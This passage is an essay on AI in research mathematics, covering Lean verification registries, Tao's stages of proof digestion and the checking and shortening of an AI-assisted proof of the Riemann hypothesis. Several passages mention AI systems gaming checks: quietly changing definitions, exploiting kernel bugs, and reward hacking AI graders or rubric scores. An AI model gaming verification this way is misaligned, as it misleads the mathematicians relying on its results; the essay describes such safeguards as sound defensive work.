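A normal proof uses at most three standard axioms. To use Comparator, the person who wants the proof first writes the statement in a separate file. The tool then checks that the submitted proof establishes that exact statement, so an AI system cannot quietly change a definition to make the problem easier.

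The Fermat proof uses only the three standard axioms, and its statement matches Mathlib's. Buzzard ran the standard checking tool himself. He also had an AI agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then inspected the roughly 100 lines it found, which were harmless. He thinks it extremely unlikely that the agents completed the proof by exploiting a bug.

Few readers of a new theorem would know how to check a Lean proof of it themselves, so Tao and others helped set up Palomar, a public registry of results verified in Lean. According to *Palomar*, the announcement on Tao's blog What's new, someone has to check that Lean accepts the proof, that it contains no cheats such as added axioms, and that the formal statement means the same as the informal one.

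Palomar automates most of the first two tasks and makes the third easier. Under its submission template, authors put the statement in a file of at most 1,000 lines, separate from the proof. That file can import definitions only from Lean itself, Mathlib or two other approved libraries. Palomar then runs Comparator with two extra kernels. Authors must also disclose how they used automation and which sources the result came from. According to the template, passing these checks does not establish that a result is new, significant or faithful to its source.

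### AI systems that read ordinary proofs

Mathematicians can also ask a language model to read a proof written in English. This avoids the work of formalizing the proof, and the model can point out missing citations or a confusing explanation, which Lean cannot do.

But an AI verifier can miss many errors. In Google DeepMind's first sweep of the Erdős problems, more than two-thirds of the gradable answers that the AI verifier accepted were technically wrong. We can't tell from this figure what share of all wrong answers it accepted, because that also depends on how many wrong answers it rejected. Models have improved since then, so the current error rate is probably lower.

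A failed formalization can also be more informative than a critical review. Buzzard asked Fable and ChatGPT to write up some theory he needed for his own Fermat project. He read the document and missed an error. When a group called Logos tried to formalize the document, its tool found an explicit counterexample to one of the claims. Buzzard could check the counterexample directly, whereas if an AI reader had only said that a step looked doubtful, he would have had to decide whether to believe it.

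In his 2026 Stanford keynote, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao said that AI graders could at best be an extra filter because other AI systems would learn to exploit them.

### "Merely true"

In the same talk, Tao distinguished two kinds of proof formalization. In a "merely true" formalization, people only want to know whether the theorem holds and do not care how ugly the code is. In the other kind, they also want code that others can read, reuse and combine with existing work. He thought AI was already suitable for the first kind, but should handle only small, well-defined tasks under human direction in the second.

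He imagined an AI system turning the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is spread over many papers, into a million lines of tangled code. Mathematicians would be more certain that the theorem is true but would learn nothing else. They might also find it harder to recruit people to write a good version, because someone would already have claimed credit for the first one.

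The sphere packing team had just faced this problem. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) writes that Math, Inc. had worked with the volunteers in November, then went silent and finished the proof in secret. Another mathematician called it a "drive-by proving". The volunteers had wanted to understand the proof better and build a library that others could use, and part of the project was meant to become a student's thesis. Avigad considers the formalization on its own close to worthless, since nobody doubted Viazovska's result. Math, Inc. later agreed to credit the team and help improve the code.

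By that standard, formalizing the Fermat proof also added little, since Buzzard had already put the probability that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9%. A formalization that shows only that a proof is correct is worth much more when the proof is new and no person has read it, as with many of OpenAI's October papers.

The quality of the code also affects how much effort the next proof takes. Most of the work on Fermat went into background theory that other projects need too, and reusing it would save them that work. Buzzard thinks AI-written formalizations are now solid enough to build on, but he reports that the Fermat code takes nearly twenty times as long as Mathlib to compile, even on a 96-core machine.

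None of it can go into Mathlib as it stands. Mathlib's reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code because most of what they receive is poor, and the library does not accept AI reviews. About 3,000 proposed changes were open when Anthropic announced its proof, and more than 600 of them were active in the review queue. AI has made individual theorems easy to check but has added to the backlog of code that people have to review.

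One response is to keep the two kinds of code apart. In February, Buzzard (2026) asked in *sloplib* what was wrong with letting AI write theory that his project needed, even if its proofs were ten times too long. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, describes a proposal by Kim Morrison and Commelin for a separate library whose contents would only have to be true. Tau Ceti, which began in July, is more ambitious. AI systems write all of its code and criticise each other's work, while people decide what the library should cover. Its organisers want general, reusable code and call the project an experiment. If it succeeds, Tao's advice to restrict AI to small tasks will be out of date.

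### Missing definitions

Mathematicians cannot formalize a theorem until they can state it in the proof assistant. Buzzard checked the Grothendieck counterexample in five minutes because Mathlib already defined every concept in the statement, but Mathlib lacks definitions that much of modern research needs. One example in his essay *Accelerating mathematics* is the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures that links number theory to the study of symmetry. Adding its definitions takes an expert in both the Langlands programme and a proof assistant, and Buzzard says that technology companies keep hiring the people he trains.

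Less specialised subjects can have gaps too. In 2023, Tao's volunteers spent much of their first week on probability because Mathlib did not yet have Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty.

AI systems can now write definitions, as they did for class field theory, but a wrong definition is harder to catch than a wrong proof. Lean rejects a faulty step in a proof, but it can accept a valid definition that describes the wrong object. People can test a definition by proving facts that ought to follow from it, though that does not guarantee it is right. If a theorem depends on fifty new definitions, its reader has to check all fifty, even if nobody reads the proof. So checking takes the least work in established fields such as elementary number theory and the most where mathematicians are still inventing the concepts.

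### Why this does not extend to experiments

Proof assistants can also help with some work outside pure mathematics. A computer program is already a formal object, so people can prove that it meets its specification. According to Lean's timeline for July 2026, Microsoft has used Lean to verify cryptographic software.

Misformalization is a much larger problem in empirical science. Scientists can state a theory precisely and prove what follows from it, but the kernel cannot check whether the theory matches the world. If a model assumes that a drug leaves the body at a constant rate, Lean can confirm that the predicted dose follows from the model, but the dose can still be wrong for patients because the assumption is false, which only measurements can show.

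## Tao's later account: from checking proofs to understanding them

As AI made proofs easier to check, Tao began to place the bottleneck at a later stage, which by early May 2026 he was calling digestion. In this stage, people work to understand a proof, explain it, connect it to earlier work and use it.

| 2026 | Where | Tao's stages | Where the work piles up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | UCLA event | Six tasks, from generating problems to communicating results | Verification |
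| 20 March | Interview with Patel | Generating ideas, then verifying and evaluating them | Verification and evaluation |
| Spring | Mastodon thread and Stanford keynote | Generation, verification, digestion | Digestion |
| July and August | Congress lecture and essay | Generation, verification, exposition, acceptance, canonicalization | Every stage after generation |

### Three stages

In the Mastodon thread, Tao wrote that mathematics was moving from proof scarcity to "proof abundance", in which proofs are produced faster than people can check, explain and absorb them. He saw a growing mismatch between generating, verifying and digesting proofs.

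In the Stanford keynote, whose transcript went online on 4 May, Tao said nobody had needed to separate the three stages before. Until about a year earlier, all three were hard and people did most of the work, so someone who had spent months finding a proof had usually checked and understood it along the way. AI then sped up the first two stages, while the third "has not budged". Tao counts a correct proof that nobody understands as only two-thirds of a proof.

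His example was the AI proof of Erdős problem 1196. One of its key lemmas is Mertens's theorem, a standard nineteenth-century result about prime numbers, but the proof doesn't identify it as such. A human author would have simply cited the theorem. Readers who don't recognise it may mistake it for one of the proof's main new ideas.

An audience member asked whether this was new, citing Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set containing a positive share of the whole numbers contains evenly spaced runs of every length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. The first proof was complicated and opaque, and mathematicians later celebrated clearer ones. Tao agreed that digestion had always worked like this, and that the first person to prove a theorem is often not the best person to explain it. But he said that in the past there were roughly enough people to digest the proofs that others found. He worried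 about having 10 or 100 such results and only one Tim Gowers, who found one of the clearer proofs.

Tao's March claim about verification was reasonable when he made it. That month, Klowden and Tao (2026) estimated in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that formalizing a proof took five to ten times as long as writing it. By July, Buzzard could get a formal version of a 12-page argument four hours after asking for it.

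### Did "evaluation" already include digestion?

Tao told Patel that people had to assess which ideas move a subject forward and which are dead ends. That is a different task from understanding a proof. Mathematicians can tell that a proof of a famous conjecture matters on the day it appears, before anyone has understood it. They also sometimes find that a proof they understand completely is unimportant.

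Later in the interview, Patel asked about a famous problem whose only proof was an unreadable mass of Lean code. Tao said he was "not as worried" about this as some people, because once a proof exists, mathematicians can study each lemma separately, remove parts to see which are needed, and have AI summarise or simplify the rest. He imagined whole professions doing this work of digestion, which he described as a promising new activity rather than a bottleneck.

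He was more worried in the paper he wrote with Tanya Klowden, who studies art. Klowden and Tao observe that experienced mathematicians judge an argument by its "smell" before they check it. A good proof has a recognisable strategy, and a reader can tell which steps are new and which matter most. An AI system trained only on formal correctness might produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every test but from which readers learn very little. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that Lean accepted, although some of their steps were redundant or inexplicable. Klowden and Tao warn that even with perfect checking, mathematics could end up with a great many papers that are correct and new but give neither their authors nor their readers any intuition.

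Tao already had the idea of digestion in March, but he had not made it part of his claim about the bottleneck. His two attitudes conflict less than they seem to, because Patel had asked about a single famous proof, which many people would volunteer to analyze. In the spring Tao was thinking of a stream of less famous ones.

### Five goals for problem solving

Tao divided the process further in his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, and in the essay based on it, dated 18 August. He asked mathematicians to assume that AI would soon do a reasonable share of their research tasks, and to work out what they wanted from it. He began with the simplest goal for problem solving, found a way to meet it badly, added a condition to prevent that, and repeated these steps.

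| Goal | How someone could still meet it badly |
|---|---|
| Solve as many open problems as possible | Many of the solutions are wrong |
| Also verify the solutions | Nobody understands them, including the people who prompted the AI |
| Also communicate them clearly | They read well, but other mathematicians don't use them |
| Also have mathematicians digest and accept them | They stay scattered across the research literature |
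| Also make them part of the standard theory | Tao leaves this open, and labels the goal "final attempt?" |

Mathematicians knew about the first failure long before AI, since any mathematician with a public email address already received supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. The second is newer because, when people wrote all the proofs, at least the author normally understood each one.

Authors cannot reach the fourth goal alone, because it depends on other people. They can help by describing their insights, their false starts and how they found the proof. AI companies often keep this information secret. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao told the congress that mathematicians used to present results without further explanation, which worked "until we figured out a way to automate outcomes without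 process".

Tao calls the last stage canonicalization. Mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, connect it to related results and add it to textbooks. Kepler's laws went through a similar process. Kepler needed years of trial and error to find them, but a physics student can now derive all three from Newton's law of gravity in a few pages.

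Tao considers canonicalization the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one least suited to AI. Many applications have to wait for it, because engineers and physicists generally learn their mathematics from textbooks rather than from the latest papers. AI companies depend on it too, because they train their models on theories mathematicians have spent centuries tidying up.

### Proof indigestion

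Tao expects a backlog between each of the five stages and the next, a condition he calls "proof indigestion". Proofs will wait for someone to check them, checked proofs for a readable write-up, readable papers for referees, and published papers for someone to work them into the standard theory.

Some invented numbers show why faster checking would not cure it. Suppose AI produces 100 proofs a month, and mathematicians can check 50, write up 20, referee 10 and work 2 into the standard theory. The four backlogs then grow by 50, 30, 10 and 8 a month. If Lean checks all 100, the backlog of unchecked proofs stops growing, but the backlog of proofs waiting to be written up grows by 80 a month instead of 30, and the standard theory still gains only two results a month.

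The other 98 may still be useful. Most papers written by people never reach a textbook either, and a routine lemma can stay in a database until somebody needs it. The last backlog does harm only if important results get stuck in it, and Tao does not estimate how many would.

### Why the goals come apart

Tao lists several aims of mathematics: solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world, training students, sustaining a community and creating things of lasting beauty. These aims used to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem often invented a technique, other mathematicians took it up, students learned it and somebody wrote a textbook. Mathematicians could therefore measure progress by the problems they solved and leave the other aims unstated.

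David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, an April essay that Tao recommends, describes the same arrangement from his own experience. Bessis left academic research to found a machine-learning company. He is proudest of two definitions in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal, but he owes his reputation to using one of them to solve a well-known conjecture. Mathematicians created value by inventing concepts, he writes, but "only theorems could put bread on the table". The system was fair as long as hardly anyone could prove a major theorem without a new idea. He thinks AI has begun to exploit its weakness.

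Goodhart's law, that a measure fails once people target it, applies here as it does to refereeing. The economist Charles Goodhart first observed this in monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its usual form. If nine in ten human proofs came with an explanation other people could use, a field that produced 100 human proofs a year would get 90 usable explanations. If only one in ten AI proofs came with one, and the field switched entirely to AI and produced 500 proofs a year, it would solve five times as many problems but get only 50 usable explanations, 44% fewer than before.

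Tao expects AI to make this problem worse, partly because it is good at producing work that merely looks satisfactory. Another reason is that AI companies profit from achievements they can demonstrate and quote, and a solved problem is easier to advertise than a better textbook.

Tao's language became stronger in the autumn. In September he was one of 25 Fields medallists who signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which says that the companies' use of problem solving as a benchmark harms mathematics. In his October slides, he wrote that further "blind optimization" of problem solving alone was now "actively harmful".

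A premature claim can do harm even without AI. Bessis once announced a theorem at the bottom of the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would do so, but he now thinks claiming the result removed the incentive. An AI company that announces hundreds of results could have the same effect on a much larger scale.

### Thurston's answer

Tao and Bessis both draw on William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston wrote that mathematicians are not trying to fill "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He judged their success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively" about mathematics.

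Thurston made his case for understanding about three decades before AI could prove research theorems, so mathematicians did not invent this value in response to AI. That matters because the emphasis on understanding could look like an excuse. But Thurston's essay gives no reason to think that understanding will stay difficult for machines. Tao's bottleneck has moved from verification to digestion, and a sceptic might expect it to move again as soon as AI can digest proofs. Klowden and Tao recognise this danger and warn against a "god of the gaps" philosophy, in which people defend human achievement by pointing to an ever shorter list of things AI cannot do.

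### Proofs that read too smoothly

One possible remedy is to have AI write better explanations. Tao expects it to get much better at this, but he thinks authors can polish a proof too much. People who write up a difficult argument tend to leave signs of the difficulty, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have obviously rewritten several times. Readers use these signs to decide where to slow down. If an AI system polishes every step equally, the hard steps look like the routine ones, and the proof becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from".

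Tao illustrates this with a page from a 1991 paper by the Belgian mathematician Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes that Tao wrote when he was much younger. Working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and eventually he sought them out. But Tao became one of the best mathematicians in the world, and other readers may have given up. The argument is more convincing as advice to mark the hard steps clearly, which an author can do without making the rest of the paper hard to read.

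### The talk rule

Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can show convincingly that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. He would regard a proof that nobody can properly explain as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". At Stanford he also wanted the speaker to take questions, which is a harder test because someone could rehearse a talk that AI had written.

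The rule works well against the submissions that were piling up at the Erdős problems site, because it gives submitters a reason to do some of the checking. It is less convincing for a useful theorem that nobody can explain.

An airline might use a program to schedule its crews, and an AI system might prove in Lean that the program always finds a valid schedule within a minute for any timetable up to a certain size. The formal statement is short and specialists agree that it expresses the intended claim, but the proof runs to 100,000 lines and nobody can explain why it works. The airline can still rely on the theorem. If the people who ran the AI system followed Tao's rule, they would withhold a useful result, and someone else might waste time trying to prove it.

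Bessis allows for such cases. He thinks it would be entirely rational to spend $10 billion of computing on the equations that govern the plasma in a fusion reactor if this led to working power stations sooner, even if people needed another century or two to understand the answer. He would not say the same about the Riemann hypothesis, which people want to prove mainly for what they would learn.

Cohn is less willing to separate use from understanding. He argues that people who lack the crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't just ask mathematicians for answers without reasons. The airline would run into this problem when it changed its rules on rest breaks. The theorem covers only the old rules, and without an explanation of why it holds, nobody could say whether a similar guarantee was likely to hold for the new ones.

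Tao sees a place for results that bring little insight. At Stanford he described explicit analytic number theory, where specialists work out the exact constants in known theorems, such as a bound that holds once n is larger than 10⁴⁶. When someone improves one constant, others have to recalculate the constants that depend on it, like cells in a spreadsheet. He called this work perfect for AI because no one wants to do it. Such results could still pass the talk rule, since an expert can explain the method without the arithmetic.

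The proof of the four colour theorem passes the talk rule for a similar reason. The theorem is that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to a long list of cases and having a computer check them. No person could hold all the cases in mind, but Appel and Haken could explain the strategy and answer questions about it. The rule therefore excludes fewer computer proofs than it might seem to.

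The scheduling theorem would still fail. The sensible solution is to separate recording a result from publishing a paper about it. Palomar, the registry Tao helped set up, could list the theorem immediately, while a journal waited for an author who could explain it. This may be close to what he intends, although his rule makes no exception for registries.

In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, Max Weinreich (2026) opposes any use of AI in mathematics, but suggests that if it becomes normal, journals should take the more radical step of replacing authorship with co-ownership. Anyone who showed the understanding we now expect of an author could become a co-owner of a result, even after publication. An hour's talk is a fairly weak test of understanding compared with explaining a whole paper in full to a sceptical audience, which Weinreich points out often takes an entire graduate course.

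### What the five stages leave out

In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Silvère Gangloff (2026) objects that Tao's stages follow a claim from its first proof to the textbooks but do not explain where the claim and its concepts came from. In 1936, for example, Alan Turing noticed that he could treat a clerk following a rulebook as a mathematical object. This idea became the basis of the theory of computation, and Turing had to have it before there was any theorem to prove. Gangloff argues that as proofs become easier to get, inventing such concepts becomes the scarce and valuable part of mathematics, and he suspects that current AI systems cannot do it at all.

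Gangloff is right about the gap, which Tao's earlier account did not have. The six tasks Tao listed at UCLA in March began with generating problems. His later version adds stages at the end but leaves out generating problems, because he was analysing only problem solving. Tao says theory building is at least as important and needs a separate analysis. Gangloff's claim about what AI cannot do is much less secure. He calls it a bet he could lose, and he would lose it if an AI system proposed a new kind of object that mathematicians later found fruitful.

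Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, thinks Tao's lecture focused too much on AI systems that prove theorems. He says that mathematicians who accept that picture can only look for "a meaningful residue". He would rather they used computers in new ways, such as training neural networks to find patterns in mathematical data, or running solvers that search for objects satisfying a long list of conditions. He admits that these methods have been far less successful than theorem provers, but points out that companies have spent far less on them.

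Tao and Avigad differ mostly in emphasis. Tao has used such tools himself, in a project that settled 22 million small algebra questions, about 95% of them with older, conventional theorem provers. But Avigad identifies a drawback in Tao's account. Many people became mathematicians because they enjoy getting lost in a problem, and they may not want to spend their careers explaining what a machine has found.

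### Can AI digest proofs too?

In the Stanford discussion, someone asked whether developers could train AI to digest proofs by having people rate its attempts. Tao said no. Developers could write a scoring guide that rewards a paper for citing the right sources and highlighting the right steps, but a model trained heavily on those scores would learn to exploit them, a problem known as reward hacking. It would produce papers that seem to explain a proof but stress the wrong things. He added that a paper's importance sometimes becomes clear only years later, when someone connects it to another field, so raters can't score it at the time.

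This is a good argument against relying on a score, but it does not show that AI will explain proofs badly. In April, Bessis put current models' ability to canonicalize mathematics at barely above zero, but he expects machines to surpass people at that too one day. Readers can also judge an explanation by trying to use it to prove something related, which is a harder test to fake. This takes a person's time, so developers could not repeat it millions of times in training, but mathematicians could use it to decide which explanations to trust.

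Even excellent explanations would leave people with a lot to read. If such explanations cut the time an expert needs to understand a result from 40 hours to 10, the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release would still take 3,720 hours, or about two years of one person's work.

The best test so far came in July, with the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas, such as

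(x, y) → (x + y², y)

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. For this map it is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, (u, v) → (u − v², v), puts every point back where it was. The conjecture is that a polynomial map can always be undone this way if its determinant is a constant other than zero.

On 20 July Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables, crediting Claude Fable with work that led to it. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) describe checking it in the proof assistant Isabelle and report that Lean checks appeared the same day. People can also check the counterexample by hand, but seeing where the formulas came from is much harder.

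Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new, the next day. Weinreich notes that, by Tao's account, the post reports explanations Tao got from AI. Weinreich compares this to a trick in which a novice plays two chess grandmasters at once and is sure to win one game or draw both, but only by relaying each one's moves to the other.

The comparison is unfair to Tao, who understands the mathematics and could answer questions about it. His post suggests that AI can speed up digestion when an expert asks the questions, so "has not budged" was already too strong by July. But one quick post did not complete the digestion. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen found simple properties that explain which combinations of variables appear in the counterexample, but could not explain the coefficients.

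## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked before it was understood

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is short enough to check by hand. Four months after announcing it, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day, although nobody outside the project could yet explain it. Patel had asked Tao about almost exactly this case in March, so we can compare Tao's answers with what happened.

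### What the hypothesis says

The Riemann zeta function begins as a simple sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. Some of its zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the error in Gauss's more accurate formula for the number of primes up to x is never much larger than √x. For x = 1,000,000, the formula gives about 130 primes too many, and √x is 1,000. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) compares the primes with the random model. If Riemann was right, their count stays about as close to its expected value as it would if the primes were random.

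Alpöge and Claude also proved a generalized version for the Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function but are used to study particular kinds of primes, such as those ending in 7.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Alpöge's announcement was a four-page note. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* and reports that its timeline covers less than six weeks, from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November.

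Mathematicians long ago proved an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, limits the number N of solutions to an equation. Stepanov builds a polynomial of degree D that has a zero of multiplicity m at every solution, so each of these zeros counts m times. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, so mN is at most D. N is therefore at most D/m, and a larger m gives a better limit. But people detect multiple zeros by differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number such as 15.

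Alpöge had a simplified problem in which new ideas took the place of multiplicity, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. They looked at chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Claude suggested that for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should have √X links, or 1,000 links for primes up to a million. Alpöge singled this out as the line that would astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

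Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into three steps. First, the chains of theta lifts, together with much existing number theory, give an upper bound only slightly above √x for a certain sum over primes, throughout long ranges of x. Second, analysis shows that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would make the sum exceed that bound. For example, a zero with a real part of 0.6 would make the sum swing by roughly x^0.6 in both directions, which is about 250 times √x at x = 10²⁴. Third, the symmetry of the zeros rules out any with a real part below 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4 and so on.

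Nearly all the difficulty is in getting the ceiling. The other two steps use ideas that specialists already knew.

### A day of checking

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published a guide, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), with four questions to ask about an AI-written Lean proof. The certification in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four.

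| Question | What the community did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Relied on Mathlib's definition, which experts had already vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Compared it, using two tools, with a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
| Is the proof valid? | Ran several checkers, written in different programming languages |

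People had to answer the first question themselves. Slightly rearranged, Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is:

```lean
∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬∃ m : ℕ, s = -2 * (m + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even integer. The statement would be false without the exception for negative even integers. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

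The generalized hypothesis needed more care because its formal statements came with the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests them by removing one condition at a time. Some L-functions have zeros with a real part of exactly 0. One of them is the sum over odd numbers only, which equals

(1 − 2⁻ˢ) ζ(s)

The first factor is zero at about 9.06i, whose real part is 0. A version of the hypothesis that covered real parts from 0 to 1 inclusive would therefore be false, and the release correctly requires a real part strictly greater than 0.

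This theorem was unusually easy to check because Mathlib already contained the zeta function. By contrast, according to Xena, the start-up Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

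The rest of the work was mechanical. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded his progress on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then exported the proof as a 62-gigabyte file of raw data, so that no malicious code in the source could interfere with the checks. The independent kernel nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes, and a newer checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

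Joachim Breitner wrote con-leche in response to the kernel bugs of that summer. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he had seen no AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked, but he wanted a checker that was mathematically proven never to accept a false statement. The guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, as most of mathematics does. Breitner began experimenting at the end of July and had just finished con-leche when Alpöge's proof came out.

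Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors. Both Rubinstein and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Although Claude had also helped to write the proof, the agent only operated checking programs that other people had built, and both mathematicians published enough for anyone to repeat the work.

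### How long earlier proofs took

According to Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof. Some proofs have taken years. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and specialists were still filling in details in 2006. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees spent several years on it and reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not check everything. Hales and a large team then wrote a formal proof, which they finished in 2014.

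Alpöge's release was too long for any panel of referees to read. Printed out, the proof would run to about 250,000 pages, which would take one person about 50 years to read at 20 pages every working day.

The slower method's one advantage was that the people who checked a proof usually understood it by the end. The mathematicians who worked through Perelman's papers wrote book-length explanations of them. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's proof and learned only that it was correct.

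### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Shortly after the announcement, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). On the day of the announcement, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how well people had digested them and put this one last. From a very early look, he could tell only that it seemed to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry. He expected digestion to take some time, but noted that mathematicians at least had a human author to ask.

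People first tried to shorten the proof. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, published by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, follows a public project called rh-trim, whose members mapped the files and looked for code to delete. They found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest built the tools that argument needed, including established theories not yet in Mathlib. Only one of the 175,000 files contained any comments. Automatic tools could remove only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

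On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite. It came in a compact version of about 76,000 lines and a longer one of about 300,000, with explanatory notes and a guide for readers. The compact version compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core computer, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. Rubinstein checked the compact version too and confirmed it.

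QbitAI roughly estimates that 76,000 lines correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages. That is still a very long proof, but a small group of specialists could read it in a few months. Alpöge had written in his note that he expected the argument to be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and the simplification took five days.

Other people wrote explanations. Rubinstein posted 164 pages on 21 November and 265 pages the next day, written with Claude and two other AI systems. They explain how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality and reduce that inequality to thirteen simpler statements, but they don't prove any of the thirteen outright. McBurnett lists a later 45-page outline of the shortened proof, also by Rubinstein, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, which states exactly which steps it assumes without proof.

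These guides appeared quickly because they could leave gaps. An author who cannot prove a step normally cannot publish the proof. Rubinstein could mark such a step as missing and point to the Lean code, so readers knew the gap could be filled. This new way of writing about a proof depends on having a formal version.

On 1 December Jack Thorne, a Cambridge number theorist, lectured on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Thorne works on the Langlands programme, so he already knew many of the tools. Eleven days after the release, someone other than an author could therefore partly meet Tao's talk rule, although one lecture cannot cover the details of a proof this long.

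By the end of November, Axiom had also extended the method to similar functions for whole families of larger number systems, assuming three published theorems. This shows that AI systems can reuse the method, but it is little evidence of how well people understand it. Aaronson expects human understanding to take years. Progress in the first eleven days was faster than his forecast suggests, but nobody had yet published a complete proof that a person could read from start to finish.

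### Tao's answers in March

Patel asked Tao whether a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to contain new ideas, or could be "assembly code gobbledygook". Tao said nobody knew, since the four colour theorem may have no better proof than the computer's long list of cases. But he doubted the Riemann hypothesis would be proved this way. He expected it to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

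That looks right so far. The proof doesn't go through a long list of cases, and it connects Stepanov's method with theta lifts in a way that surprised its author. This seems to be a new connection rather than a new type of mathematics, but that assessment could change as people study the proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, pointed out two days after the release that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from the proof.

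Tao also said that fully autonomous, one-shot attempts were the wrong approach to such problems, and that he could imagine "smart humans assisted by extremely powerful AI tools" solving one. This fits well with Alpöge's account, in which he chose the approach and guided Claude to the right setting, and Claude did much of the rest. Marcus goes further and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's help does not show this, because Claude may not have needed it. To find out, someone would have to give the same model the problem many times without guidance and report every failure.

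Tao's more general doubt about one-shot attempts has held up less well, since most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. He had also told Patel that if AI solved a very famous problem, it might get lucky and find a back door that everyone else had missed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis relies on too much of modern number theory to fit that description.

He also predicted that people could study a messy proof lemma by lemma, prune it and have AI rewrite it. Studying the parts worked. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* links its map to the Lean code and checks the last two steps separately by assuming the ceiling on the prime sum. Pruning barely worked, since rh-trim could delete only 8%. Rewriting worked far better than people had reason to expect in March.

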